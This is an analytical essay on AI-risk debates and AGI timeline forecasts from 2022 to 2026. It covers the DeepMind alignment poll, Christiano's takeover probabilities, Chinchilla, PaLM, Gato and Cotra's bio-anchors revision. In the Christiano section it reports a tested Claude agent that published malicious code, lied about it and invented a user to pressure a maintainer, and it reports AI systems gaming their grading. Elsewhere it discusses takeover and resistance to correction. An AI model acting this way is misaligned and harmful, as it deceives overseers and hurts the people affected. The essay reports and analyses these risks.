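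Armstrong saw this as a much simplified version of the problem Soares had described. An AI learns a simple stand-in for what people want, but as its understanding of the world improves, the stand-in stops matching what they want. He wanted the AI's goal to change along with its understanding, so that any gain in ability would immediately change its alignment too. After many years in the area, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had contributed what they could, at least for a while, and that progress now required practical experiments.

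Soares thought asking about unclear cases was a good, simple tool that people should use, but he could not see how it would make a highly capable AI pursue any goal its developers chose. He had the same dispute with Christiano about weaker systems, and a better score on the face test would not have settled it.

Soares's imaginary conversations sometimes made the other side sound calmer than it was. In one, which he called a "fairly straw version" of views like Ngo's and Shah's, the speaker doesn't see why Soares is worried. But although Ngo thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, he argued in August, in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), that without substantial preventive action, AGIs would likely pursue goals that people would find very undesirable, with potentially catastrophic results.

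Evan Hubinger, another researcher on Soares's list, was at Anthropic three years later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### The DeepMind poll

DeepMind's alignment team was unusually well placed to assess that year's models, since DeepMind had built Chinchilla and Gato. Eight members of the team gave their opinions on each item in Yudkowsky's list in a poll run by Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika. The poll was published on 12 August (Vika, 2022, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*).

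The eight respondents rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", and many added comments. The published tables are anonymous and sort the answers to each question separately, so readers can't trace one person's answers across questions. All eight had read "AGI Ruin" at some point, but some answered from one-sentence summaries. They gave their own views, and eight volunteers from one team are not a representative sample of the field.

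The team placed 29 of the 43 items in three groups. These are the ones that matter most to the argument:

| Reaction | Item | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 2 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over |
| | 14 | Some problems appear only in dangerous conditions |
| | 16 | Training an AI on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal |
| | 23 | Accepting correction conflicts with goal-directed reasoning |
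| Most divided | 4 | The world can't agree to avoid building AGI |
| | 7 | There is no weak pivotal act |
| | 15 | Fast gains in ability may break many safeguards at once |
| | 21 | Abilities spread further than alignment |
| | 30 | No plan that people can check is powerful enough to save the world |
| Most disagreement | 6 | Somebody must perform a pivotal act |
| | 42 | A world that was going to survive would already have a plan |

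The eight researchers broadly accepted that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly and that ordinary training might well produce one. They disagreed about whether trouble would come suddenly and whether cooperation could prevent it. They mostly sided with Christiano on the pivotal act. They agreed that the period of danger has to end somehow, but rejected the idea that a small group must end it with one dramatic action.

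The agreement is weaker than the table suggests, because people often accepted a statement without accepting the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it. One respondent agreed that nothing special happens at the human level but did not expect a sudden jump past it. Others mostly agreed that there is a first critical try but called the statement misleading and pointed to Christiano's reply. The team later wrote that it should have collected separate scores for the statement and its effect on the risk. The team also did not ask for a P(doom), so the poll cannot show how far below Yudkowsky's figure these people were.

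The summary also lists seven questions that the team thought were behind the most contested items. They include whether capabilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether AI will become useful for alignment before it becomes good at deception. None of the seven is about how well PaLM or Gato performed. These specialists could disagree about doom even if they agreed on the 2022 models' scores, because they disagreed about how soon much more powerful systems would arrive and how those systems would behave.

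In a later comment, Krakovna said she had not repeated the poll, but guessed that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved slightly further from Yudkowsky's. She pointed to newer language models, which seemed surprisingly free of long-range goals for their level of ability, and whose skill at deception so far lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment.

### Christiano's figures from 2022 to 2026

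Christiano gave numbers more readily than Yudkowsky did, but they answer several different questions.

| Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Doom, in an example comparing himself with Yudkowsky | 20% |
| April 2023, podcast | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | 10–20% |
| April 2023, podcast | Doom shortly after AI reaches human level | Up to about 50% |
| April 2023, written | AI takeover | 22% |
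| April 2023, written | Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| April 2023, written | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The podcast figures caused some confusion. Bove (2023) reported Christiano's warning of a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario", and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline, though he also gave a figure of 10–20% in the same interview. Christiano then published a longer set of estimates to explain what he meant, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how they fit together. His total of 46% consists of a 22% chance of takeover, a further 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more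 destructive war, and a 15% chance that humanity ruins its prospects in some other way. He thought there was only about an even chance that a takeover would kill most people.

He warned readers not to take the figures too literally, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. That range is about two bits in log odds, so a new model would have to be strong evidence for its effect to stand out from that variation. His estimates of about 20% in April 2022 and 22% for takeover a year later are therefore practically the same, although PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came out in between.

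By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sounded far more alarmed. He opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems would be in charge and trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow it down.

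In an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Christiano expected AI to be dangerous for an old reason. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his argument that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier that year. The agent published malicious code to complete a task, then lied about it and created a false user to pressure the software's maintainer. Christiano had expected researchers to learn from this kind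 of failure in weaker systems, but being able to study it did not mean they knew how to prevent it in stronger ones.

His new reason for expecting the danger soon was the faster pace of AI progress over the previous year, especially the surge of AI-generated mathematics in October. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, quotes him calling the surge "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people, because the same thing might happen in machine learning and AI could then speed up its own development.

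In 2023, Christiano already put the chance of takeover by AI systems people built at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, and 15% given the efforts he expected. Making no effort to avoid takeover isn't the same as developing AI at full speed, but the similarity of the two 50% estimates suggests that most of the change was in his timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly found the outlook, except for its timing, remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

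Christiano had not adopted MIRI's position either. He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. But he still hoped that AI systems would work out a solution as they improved, an idea Yudkowsky had rejected in 2022.

Yudkowsky also disagreed with Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at DeepMind in 2022. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate between them in August 2026, which they began by stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that current human institutions could not align a superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

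## Alarm that cited the models of March to May 2022

Yudkowsky did not name any of that spring's models in either of his 2022 posts. Other people on LessWrong named them, sometimes within days of an announcement, and said they had shortened their timelines because of them. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on what the models could do and partly on what each person had expected.

### Chinchilla

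A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a company that trains a bigger model with the same amount of computation must use less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra computation to make models bigger. For ten times as much computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times bigger, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

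Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the formula

L(*N*, *D*) = E + A/*N*ᵅ + B/*D*ᵝ.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. If a company uses all its extra computation to make the model bigger, the third term stays large. The fitted numbers implied that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so a company with ten times the computation should train a model 3.2 times bigger on 3.2 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about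 20 tokens for each parameter. The best-known models of the time were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.8 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 8 |

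DeepMind tested the rule by building Chinchilla and comparing it with its earlier model, Gopher. The two used nearly the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and scored higher on almost every test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Guessing gives 25%, and human experts get about 90%. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher had already passed the 2022 forecast, and Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast fifteen months early.

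This was good evidence that companies could get much better models out of the chips they already had, but weaker evidence about general ability. Chinchilla did slightly worse than Gopher on college mathematics and formal logic, and an exam doesn't test whether a system can pursue a plan. The rule also pointed to a possible shortage of training text, since a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. A reader could therefore shorten their timeline because better models needed less compute than expected, or lengthen it because good text might run out.

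### PaLM

Google announced PaLM six days later. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) put the computation used to train it at about eight times that of GPT-3, or 4.5 times that of Chinchilla. Google had not followed the new rule, which would have recommended using the same computation to train a model of about 150 billion parameters on some 3 trillion tokens. Anyone who read both announcements that week could work out that PaLM was impressive but that Google's computers could already produce something better.

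PaLM's most striking results were in reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few sample problems with every step of the solution written out, then gave them a new problem. With only eight samples, PaLM got the best score yet on a set of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained specifically for those problems and paired with a second system to check its answers.

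The written steps themselves seem to have caused the improvement. When the models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or gave the reasoning after the answer, they did about as well as they had with no reasoning. Small models didn't benefit, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues collected many more cases of this kind in their study of emergence. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. They sorted 210 tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. On 42 of them, earlier models scored close to chance and a PaLM model did not. On another 45, including sudoku and finding checkmate in one move, even PaLM did no better than chance. Size wasn't the whole explanation, because on 14 of the 42 tasks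 a 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded where GPT-3, with nearly three times as many parameters, had failed.

The way a task is scored can make steady progress look sudden. If a problem takes ten steps and any mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve about 3% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 35%. On six of the tasks, the researchers found that the loss had been improving while the scores stayed near chance. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice questions and under scoring that gave partial credit, so the scoring could explain only part of the effect. They also couldn't use the loss to predict where the next jump would come.

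PaLM therefore gave people reason to think that language models might be able to reason, and to expect more surprises from larger ones. It provided little evidence about whether a model could act in the world, since it only read and wrote text. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had even less bearing on planning or reasoning.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato did act, though mostly in simulations. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned all of Gato's inputs and outputs into one long sequence of tokens. Words became tokens in the usual way, pictures became small patches, and button presses and robot joint movements became numbers. One transformer learned to predict the next token, and the software turned its predictions back into words, button presses or movements. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters, about 450 times fewer than PaLM, because the team wanted it to respond fast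 enough to control a real robot arm.

The team trained Gato on 604 tasks. On over 450 of them, it reached more than half the expert score, on a scale where zero meant acting at random. People quoted this result widely and often misunderstood it. The "expert" was usually a specialist program for that one task, and Gato had learned by copying recordings of its behaviour. The tasks were also less varied than their number suggests, since 254 of them took place in a single simulated 3D world. Gato equalled or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, so learning everything at once had made Gato worse at Atari overall, at least at that size.

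The important question for general intelligence is whether learning one thing helps a system learn another. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on some demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other tasks helped it swing up a pole and do a simulated assembly job. For collecting apples, earlier training only on tasks in the same 3D world worked just as well. In Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did better than any of the pretrained ones.

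The most encouraging result came from the real robot. After 500 demonstrations of putting a blue block on a green one, with some simulated examples added, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already been trained to put red blocks on blue ones, so the new task was only a small change. That autumn, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", though it expected larger systems to gain more.

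One ordinary transformer could evidently learn hundreds of skills, but there was much less evidence that it had learned anything more than a collection of separate skills.

### The "fire alarm"

The first public alarm came on 8 April, before Gato and four days after the PaLM announcement. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* put the chance that the world had entered "crunch-time" at more than 30%. If it had, the post estimated, AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years, between April 2025 and April 2029. An earlier version was stronger, giving two to five years until AGI and calling a fast takeoff "quite likely". The author soon said he had used the term "fast takeoff" by mistake, because his evidence was about how soon AGI would arrive, not how suddenly it would improve itself.

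He linked to PaLM, DALL-E 2 and two Twitter posts, but not to Chinchilla. He thought the week's papers together contained a large part of what someone would need to build a program like AlphaGo that worked in the real world instead of on a board, and his argument didn't depend on any one of them. He thought combining the parts would almost certainly not work immediately, but had a better than 30% chance of working after perhaps five years of research by many groups. When readers asked for the details, he gave only a hint, because he didn't want to hand a research plan to irresponsible people. As a result, readers couldn't check the step his forecast depended on.

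Some readers couldn't see what was so surprising. One pointed out that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had hardly changed in recent weeks. The author replied that such averages can take months to reflect new results and that he was writing for people who could judge the papers themselves. Another commenter put the chance of AGI within ten years below 10%. Because of PaLM, this commenter expected language models to improve faster over the next few years, but wasn't convinced they would do well in the many fields where data is scarce.

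The week may also have been less remarkable than it felt. Laboratories tend to announce results in clusters before big conferences, and if that happened here, four announcements in a week would be a poor guide to how many to expect in a year. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, were opening at the time, but nobody in the discussion found a deadline that clearly explained the cluster.

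The author had also claimed that "Crying wolf isn't really a thing here", because AI would obviously have changed society within three years even if it had not run out of control. This was the weakest part of the post. Predicting large social effects is much safer than predicting extreme danger, and someone who predicts the danger shouldn't get credit when the social effects occur. One critic complained that the author had named no event that could show him to be wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu answered the next day with their bet, which did name such events, and the author accepted the version that ran to 2026.

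He wanted AI experts to persuade their colleagues, and then governments, to restrict computing power. Other objections were about what such an alarm would do. One reader who knew people in the EA leadership also found the week's progress "pretty upsetting", but saw no plan in the post and feared that the movement would waste its influence. Another expected a successful alarm to lead to hasty, badly aimed bans and to shift power from researchers to bureaucratic agencies that the EA movement couldn't control.

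On 10 April the author added a note at the top that called the post "rash and ill-conceived". He withdrew the call for an alarm, which he now thought unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort needed. He also doubted that AGI built along these lines would rapidly make itself more intelligent. But he kept his estimate of how likely roughly human-level AI was in the near future, so the retraction is not evidence that he had changed his mind about timelines. Three years later, one reader returned to say that the post had been right and its critics wrong.

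### Was Gato an early AGI?

When DeepMind presented Gato on 12 May, a LessWrong user quoted the figure of 450 tasks and asked whether it was fair to call this AGI, though not yet superintelligence. Kokotajlo answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

Under the usual definition this is close to a contradiction, since Gato couldn't even caption photographs well. But Kokotajlo was referring to breadth. In that sense a system can be general without being very good at anything, like a small child, and the remaining work is to make it better. The phrase will alarm people who think generality is the hard part, but not those who think Gato's breadth came from imitating examples of 600 separate tasks.

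Two days later another user based a post on the phrase. He wrote it in a hurry at a workshop on AI timelines at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a first attempt to form a view without deferring to anyone, and he begged readers to tell him where he had gone wrong. He concluded that "AGI is here, and it wasn't that hard to engineer". DeepMind had taken a small language-model design, hardly adapted it to games or robots, and found that it worked. He expected much more from larger, properly tuned systems. He predicted that by 2032 there would be fully competent self-driving cars, chatbots good enough for routine customer service, and robots able to work in homes and fast-food restaurants. He said he was scared and had shortened his timeline.

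He also admitted that he had barely had a model of AI progress and that, "insofar as I had one," it had not predicted Gato.

A machine-learning researcher replied that he had been "thoroughly underwhelmed" by Gato. He said it had certainly copied many specialist programs into a single small network, but he saw no sign that it had done anything more, because the tests of transfer were mostly or entirely negative. He compared Gato to a folder of specialist programs with a script that picks the right one. In either case, a user who wanted a new skill would still have to train it.

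He also corrected the post's main evidence, that Gato matched the expert at stacking blocks after only ten examples. The expert had never trained on the block shapes used in that test, while Gato's ten examples showed exactly those shapes, so the expert was a fairly weak baseline.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. He said Gato was about what he would have expected, and that he would have been a little surprised to see much transfer in such a small model. He still expected transfer to appear as models grew, and thought it important that a single network was doing everything. He thought people were right to be frightened but should have been frightened already. He compared them to people who ignored early reports of COVID and panicked only when their own hospitals filled up.

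The researcher thought that larger versions would improve, as nearly every model did in 2022, but doubted that Gato's method would ever be the best way to do anything. Another commenter replied that learning by copying examples has advantages over a folder of programs, because the examples can come from people or from old programs that nobody can run any more. By this stage the two sides disagreed very little about what Gato could do, and mainly about what a system a thousand times larger would do. The paper reported tests of only three sizes, all small.

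One forecaster had predicted that a single AI system would pass a particular set of language and game-playing tests in 2034, when the average forecast was 2042. After Gato, the forecaster moved the prediction to 2026.

The forecast moved by eight years for a narrow reason. The forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and games in one system, so laboratories might have become able to pass the tests long before one of them tried. Gato removed that doubt because DeepMind had just built such a combination. The change therefore reflects what researchers found interesting much more than how hard AGI is, and it doesn't justify moving a forecast of transformative AI by eight years.

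### Why the same news moved some people and not others

In a related discussion, one commenter said there wasn't much news. In the commenter's view, the past two years had gone about as expected, at least for people at OpenAI and DeepMind who thought AGI would arrive in the second half of the 2020s and had "totally called all this stuff". The commenter was writing from memory and apologised for having no sources, but later added that some people with thirty-year timelines, mainly Cotra and Christiano, had also predicted these developments.

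If both groups expected the same models, the arrival of those models can't do much to settle which group is right. Let *S* be the claim that AGI arrives by 2035 and *E* the new result. Bayes' rule gives

P(*S* | *E*) = P(*S*) × P(*E* | *S*) / P(*E*).

Since P(*E* | *S*) can't be more than 1, the new forecast can't be more than P(*S*)/P(*E*). A person who was 90% sure of seeing the result can raise their forecast by at most a ninth, for example from 20% to about 22%. A person who gave the result only a 25% chance could go from 20% to as high as 80%.

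Surprise alone isn't enough, though. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo all start with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035:

| | Chance of the result if AGI comes by 2035 | Chance of the result if it comes later | Overall chance of the result | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 91% | 21% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Ana expected a model like this whether or not AGI was close, so her forecast barely changes. Ben thought it would probably appear only if AGI was close, so his forecast jumps to 50%. Cleo is the most surprised of the three, but her forecast doesn't change because she thinks the result has nothing to do with AGI.

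Their arithmetic is all correct. They disagree about the second column of percentages, which depends on how much work they think remains between a model like Gato and AGI, and rereading the Gato paper won't settle that disagreement.

Ana would have learned more if the model had failed to appear, since her forecast would have dropped from 20% to 11%. Kokotajlo took a similar risk with his 2021 forecast, because he would have had to lengthen his timeline if the laboratories had produced nothing.

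Ben has a different problem if several results arrive in the same week. He thinks the first is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. If he repeats the calculation for four results as though they were independent, he ends up at 98%. But PaLM and DALL-E 2 both came from companies training large networks on huge amounts of data. Once Ben has learned from the first result that this works better than he thought, he should find the others less surprising and give them less weight. The "fire alarm" post didn't do this multiplication, and its 30% is far below 98%. Still, people are likely to count the same evidence more than once when related announcements come close together.

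One commenter on that post said his timeline had shortened over many years. About fifteen years earlier, as a neuroscience student, he had expected AGI in 60 to 90 years. He lowered this to 40 to 60 years after AlphaGo, and to 15 to 30 after GPT-2. By April 2022, after further progress from larger models, he put 80% of his probability on the next two to fifteen years. He wrote that the latest news had reinforced this view but had "not surprised me".

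### An essay from September 2022

"Why I think strong general AI is coming soon", an essay posted in September 2022, argued for short timelines at much greater length. Its author gave a median of about 2030 and used PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato as evidence. He wrote it for a prize that a charitable fund had offered for arguments about AI risk.

Much of the essay is about how simple the successful systems were. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so GPT-3 can't solve a division problem in one step if the numbers are long enough. Yet it could write stories and working computer programs. The author asked whether the kind of intelligence people care about might need simpler machinery than long division does. He knew this couldn't be literally true, since a general intelligence ought to be able to divide, but he thought the comparison should trouble anyone who expected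 AGI to need a deep new idea.

He found Gato impressive for a similar reason. When he first heard of it, he assumed it was a set of separate modules with something directing them, but it turned out to be one small transformer. He thought Chinchilla would speed AI companies up, though some people saw it as bad news for them because it meant they would need far more text. In his view, hardly anyone had worked on using data efficiently while bigger models kept giving better results, and now everyone would. He was confident that better methods existed, because people learn to reason from far less text than GPT-3 was trained on.

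The simplicity argument gives stronger grounds for doubting old expectations than for predicting a date. If GPT-3 did more than its design seemed to allow, people had overestimated the difficulty of some tasks, but it doesn't follow that the remaining tasks are equally easy. The essay's evidence about hardware is more direct. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre chips rose about 25-fold, from $0.15 billion in mid-2016 to $3.8 billion in mid-2022. That growth was a reason to expect faster progress even without Google's announcement of PaLM.

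The author also described how his AGI forecast had changed. In 2008 he would have guessed 2080 or 2090, and AlphaGo moved his estimate to about 2050. GPT-3 had the largest effect, because OpenAI had achieved so much by scaling up a familiar design. He then concluded that AGI was probably about ten years away unless progress slowed. The models of 2022 mainly confirmed the conclusion he had reached two years earlier, because he saw in them that progress had not slowed.

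His fear of disaster depended on how soon he expected AGI. He thought people would probably be fine if it took a hundred years, but not if present designs somehow reached it the next day. He considered a 15% risk reasonable for someone who expected AGI after 2050. A model that shortened the timeline therefore gave him a direct reason for more alarm, whereas Yudkowsky's list would be nearly as bleak with a later date.

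He proposed a test for people who still expected AGI around 2080. Either they had predicted the recent progress, or they must once have expected AGI much later than 2080 and moved their date earlier when the progress surprised them. He suspected that many had done neither and had settled on a number that didn't sound too strange. The test is fair, although being surprised by a benchmark is different from being surprised about AGI, as Cleo's case illustrates.

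He said he had never heard of anyone who had foreseen it all and still had a long timeline. The commenter in May had named two people who came close, Christiano and Cotra. But Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040 the month before the essay appeared.

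## Ajeya Cotra's itemised reasons for a shorter timeline

In a post on 3 August 2022, Cotra explained why she had shortened her timeline by ten years. She gave seven reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, roughly in order of importance, and some weaker reasons for expecting it later. Readers can check whether each reason came from a new AI result or from further thought about old ones.

### How biological anchors works

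Cotra assumed that transformative AI would arrive at about the time somebody could afford the computation to train it. She told AXRP that this was a proxy, and that the true date might be earlier or later. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that number, and how fast the price of an operation will fall.
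3. Estimate how much a developer will spend on one training run, and find the year in which the budget covers the cost.

Nobody knew how many operations training would take, so Cotra used six guesses drawn from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Operations needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
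| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so even the lowest guess is more than 30,000 times higher.

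The "horizon" is how long a system has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A language model learns from every word it predicts, so its horizon is about one second of its own experience. Someone training an AI to run a company might wait months for each lesson. The computation needed for training is roughly

operations per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons,

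so a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so training under the medium-horizon anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion at that year's prices. If better algorithms cut the computation required a thousandfold by 2050, the most she allowed for this anchor, the cost would fall to $300 trillion. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, or twelve times in thirty years, which would reduce the cost by another factor of 4,096, to about $73 billion. She thought the most expensive training run might cost $1 billion in 2025 and eventually a few hundred billion, so somebody could probably afford this by 2050.

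### The forecasts of 2020 and 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's preferred version of the model gave a 46% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050. Her own median, after considering everything else she knew, was also about 2050. She gave a separate figure for 2036 because Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

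| Transformative AI by | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% | – |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | × 3.1 |
| 2040 | – | 50% | – |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% | × 1.5 |

Cotra worked out the change for 2036 herself:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05.

In Cotra's view, everything she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, which amounts to 1.6 bits of evidence in two years. This total includes her own rethinking, so the models of spring 2022 could have contributed at most that much, unless something else partly offset their effect.

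She moved twenty percentage points of probability to the years before 2036, ten from the years between 2036 and 2050 and ten from the years after 2050. So she thought AI was less likely to take until after 2050, and also that it would probably come sooner than she had expected if it arrived by then.

Her new numbers also imply a probability for each year. She had mentioned a 10% probability by 2026, which gives another point on the curve.

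| Period | Probability in the period | Average per year | Yearly chance if it has not arrived yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.5 points | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.3 points | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3 points | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.8 points | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1.0 points | 2.2% |

Readers found it odd that the probability dips between 2026 and 2030 and drops steeply after 2040. On the dip, Cotra agreed that her figure for 2026 looked a bit too high and said she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. On the later drop, one commenter said that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, he would put the chance of it arriving in the next ten years much higher than the 20% her numbers imply.

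Cotra replied that the drop might be reasonable. Spending on large models was rising quickly in 2022 because it had started low. By sometime in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing their budgets, so each extra year would add less computation. The commenter agreed that spending growth would slow, but pointed out that nobody knows when. If the slowdown might begin in 2035 or in 2055, the yearly chance should decline gradually rather than fall by two thirds in 2040. He was right about the shape of the curve. Cotra had warned that the numbers were volatile, and a median from such a rough curve could easily be off by a few years.

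### Seven reasons for an earlier date

| Order | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automating AI research would be enough | Rethinking |
| 2 | The AI need not learn new skills efficiently | Rethinking |
| 3 | A scaled-up language model deserves its own anchor | Rethinking |
| 4 | Investment and progress feed each other | Rethinking, with new economic modelling |
| 5 | Scaling had not failed | AI results since 2020 |
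| 6 | Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecast | AI results since 2020 |
| 7 | Computation was cheaper than she had assumed | Corrected data on chips |

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, first building AI developers that made the whole field ten times faster would cut the remaining time to one year. A system that can do one job should also be smaller and easier to train than one that can do every job. She credited this idea to conversations with Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman and others, not to any model.

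The arithmetic works only if human labour is what limits AI research. One commenter argued that computation limits it much more, because the experiments that advance the field are enormous. "Even if you remove the humans entirely," he wrote, the computers "still only go as far as they go." If half of those ten years were spent waiting for experiments to run, making all the human work ten times faster would reduce the total to five and a half years rather than one. He granted that human labour does limit the design of better chips, but thought that AI would find this harder to learn because companies keep much of that work private.

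This is probably the most important objection to the post, because it applies to the reason Cotra ranked highest. If it is right, an AI that can do an engineer's job would be a valuable product but wouldn't quickly lead to everything else, and her old, higher bar was correct.

**Less need for efficient learning.** People can learn a new branch of mathematics or a difficult game in days. Cotra had thought a transformative AI would need the same ability, and that the way to teach it was to have a model master one long skill after another. Each lesson would last as long as it takes to learn a skill, so she had raised her estimate of the horizon to several hours.

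By 2022 she had seen little sign that anybody could train this ability without a lot of compute. Some people cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Cotra answered that it spent those hours learning things a person watching the game would grasp in a minute or less, such as which way the paddle moves. She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned an unfamiliar one in a few hours.

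She changed her mind because she thought AI research might not require the ability at all. Engineers have written huge amounts of code for a model to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas much of a biologist's thinking never appears in the record of an experiment. A model could also try many small changes to a network and keep the ones that work. One reader thought this tinkering would find the easy improvements, but that automating science would take something more, perhaps a new learning algorithm.

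**Language models as an anchor.** In 2020 Cotra had spread the short-horizon anchor evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 and 1,000 seconds, with a typical value of 32 seconds. She now gave substantial weight to a horizon of one second, at which training the system would take about as much computation as training a brain-sized language model, or about 1/32 of the computation needed at 32 seconds. Developers might still adjust the system afterwards by rewarding good behaviour, but she expected that to take far less data than the original training.

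She said she had already thought of this in 2020 but found it less salient then. The success of language models may well have made it more salient, so "rethinking" doesn't rule out their indirect influence. But GPT-3, which came out a month before she finished most of the work on her report, could have had that effect without PaLM.

**Investment.** The 2020 report extended past trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending. Shulman suggested that Cotra model what drives them. If AI products make money, companies will invest more in research, and if AI does some of that research, progress speeds up again. Tom Davidson published a full model of this idea in 2023. Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Davidson's version moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

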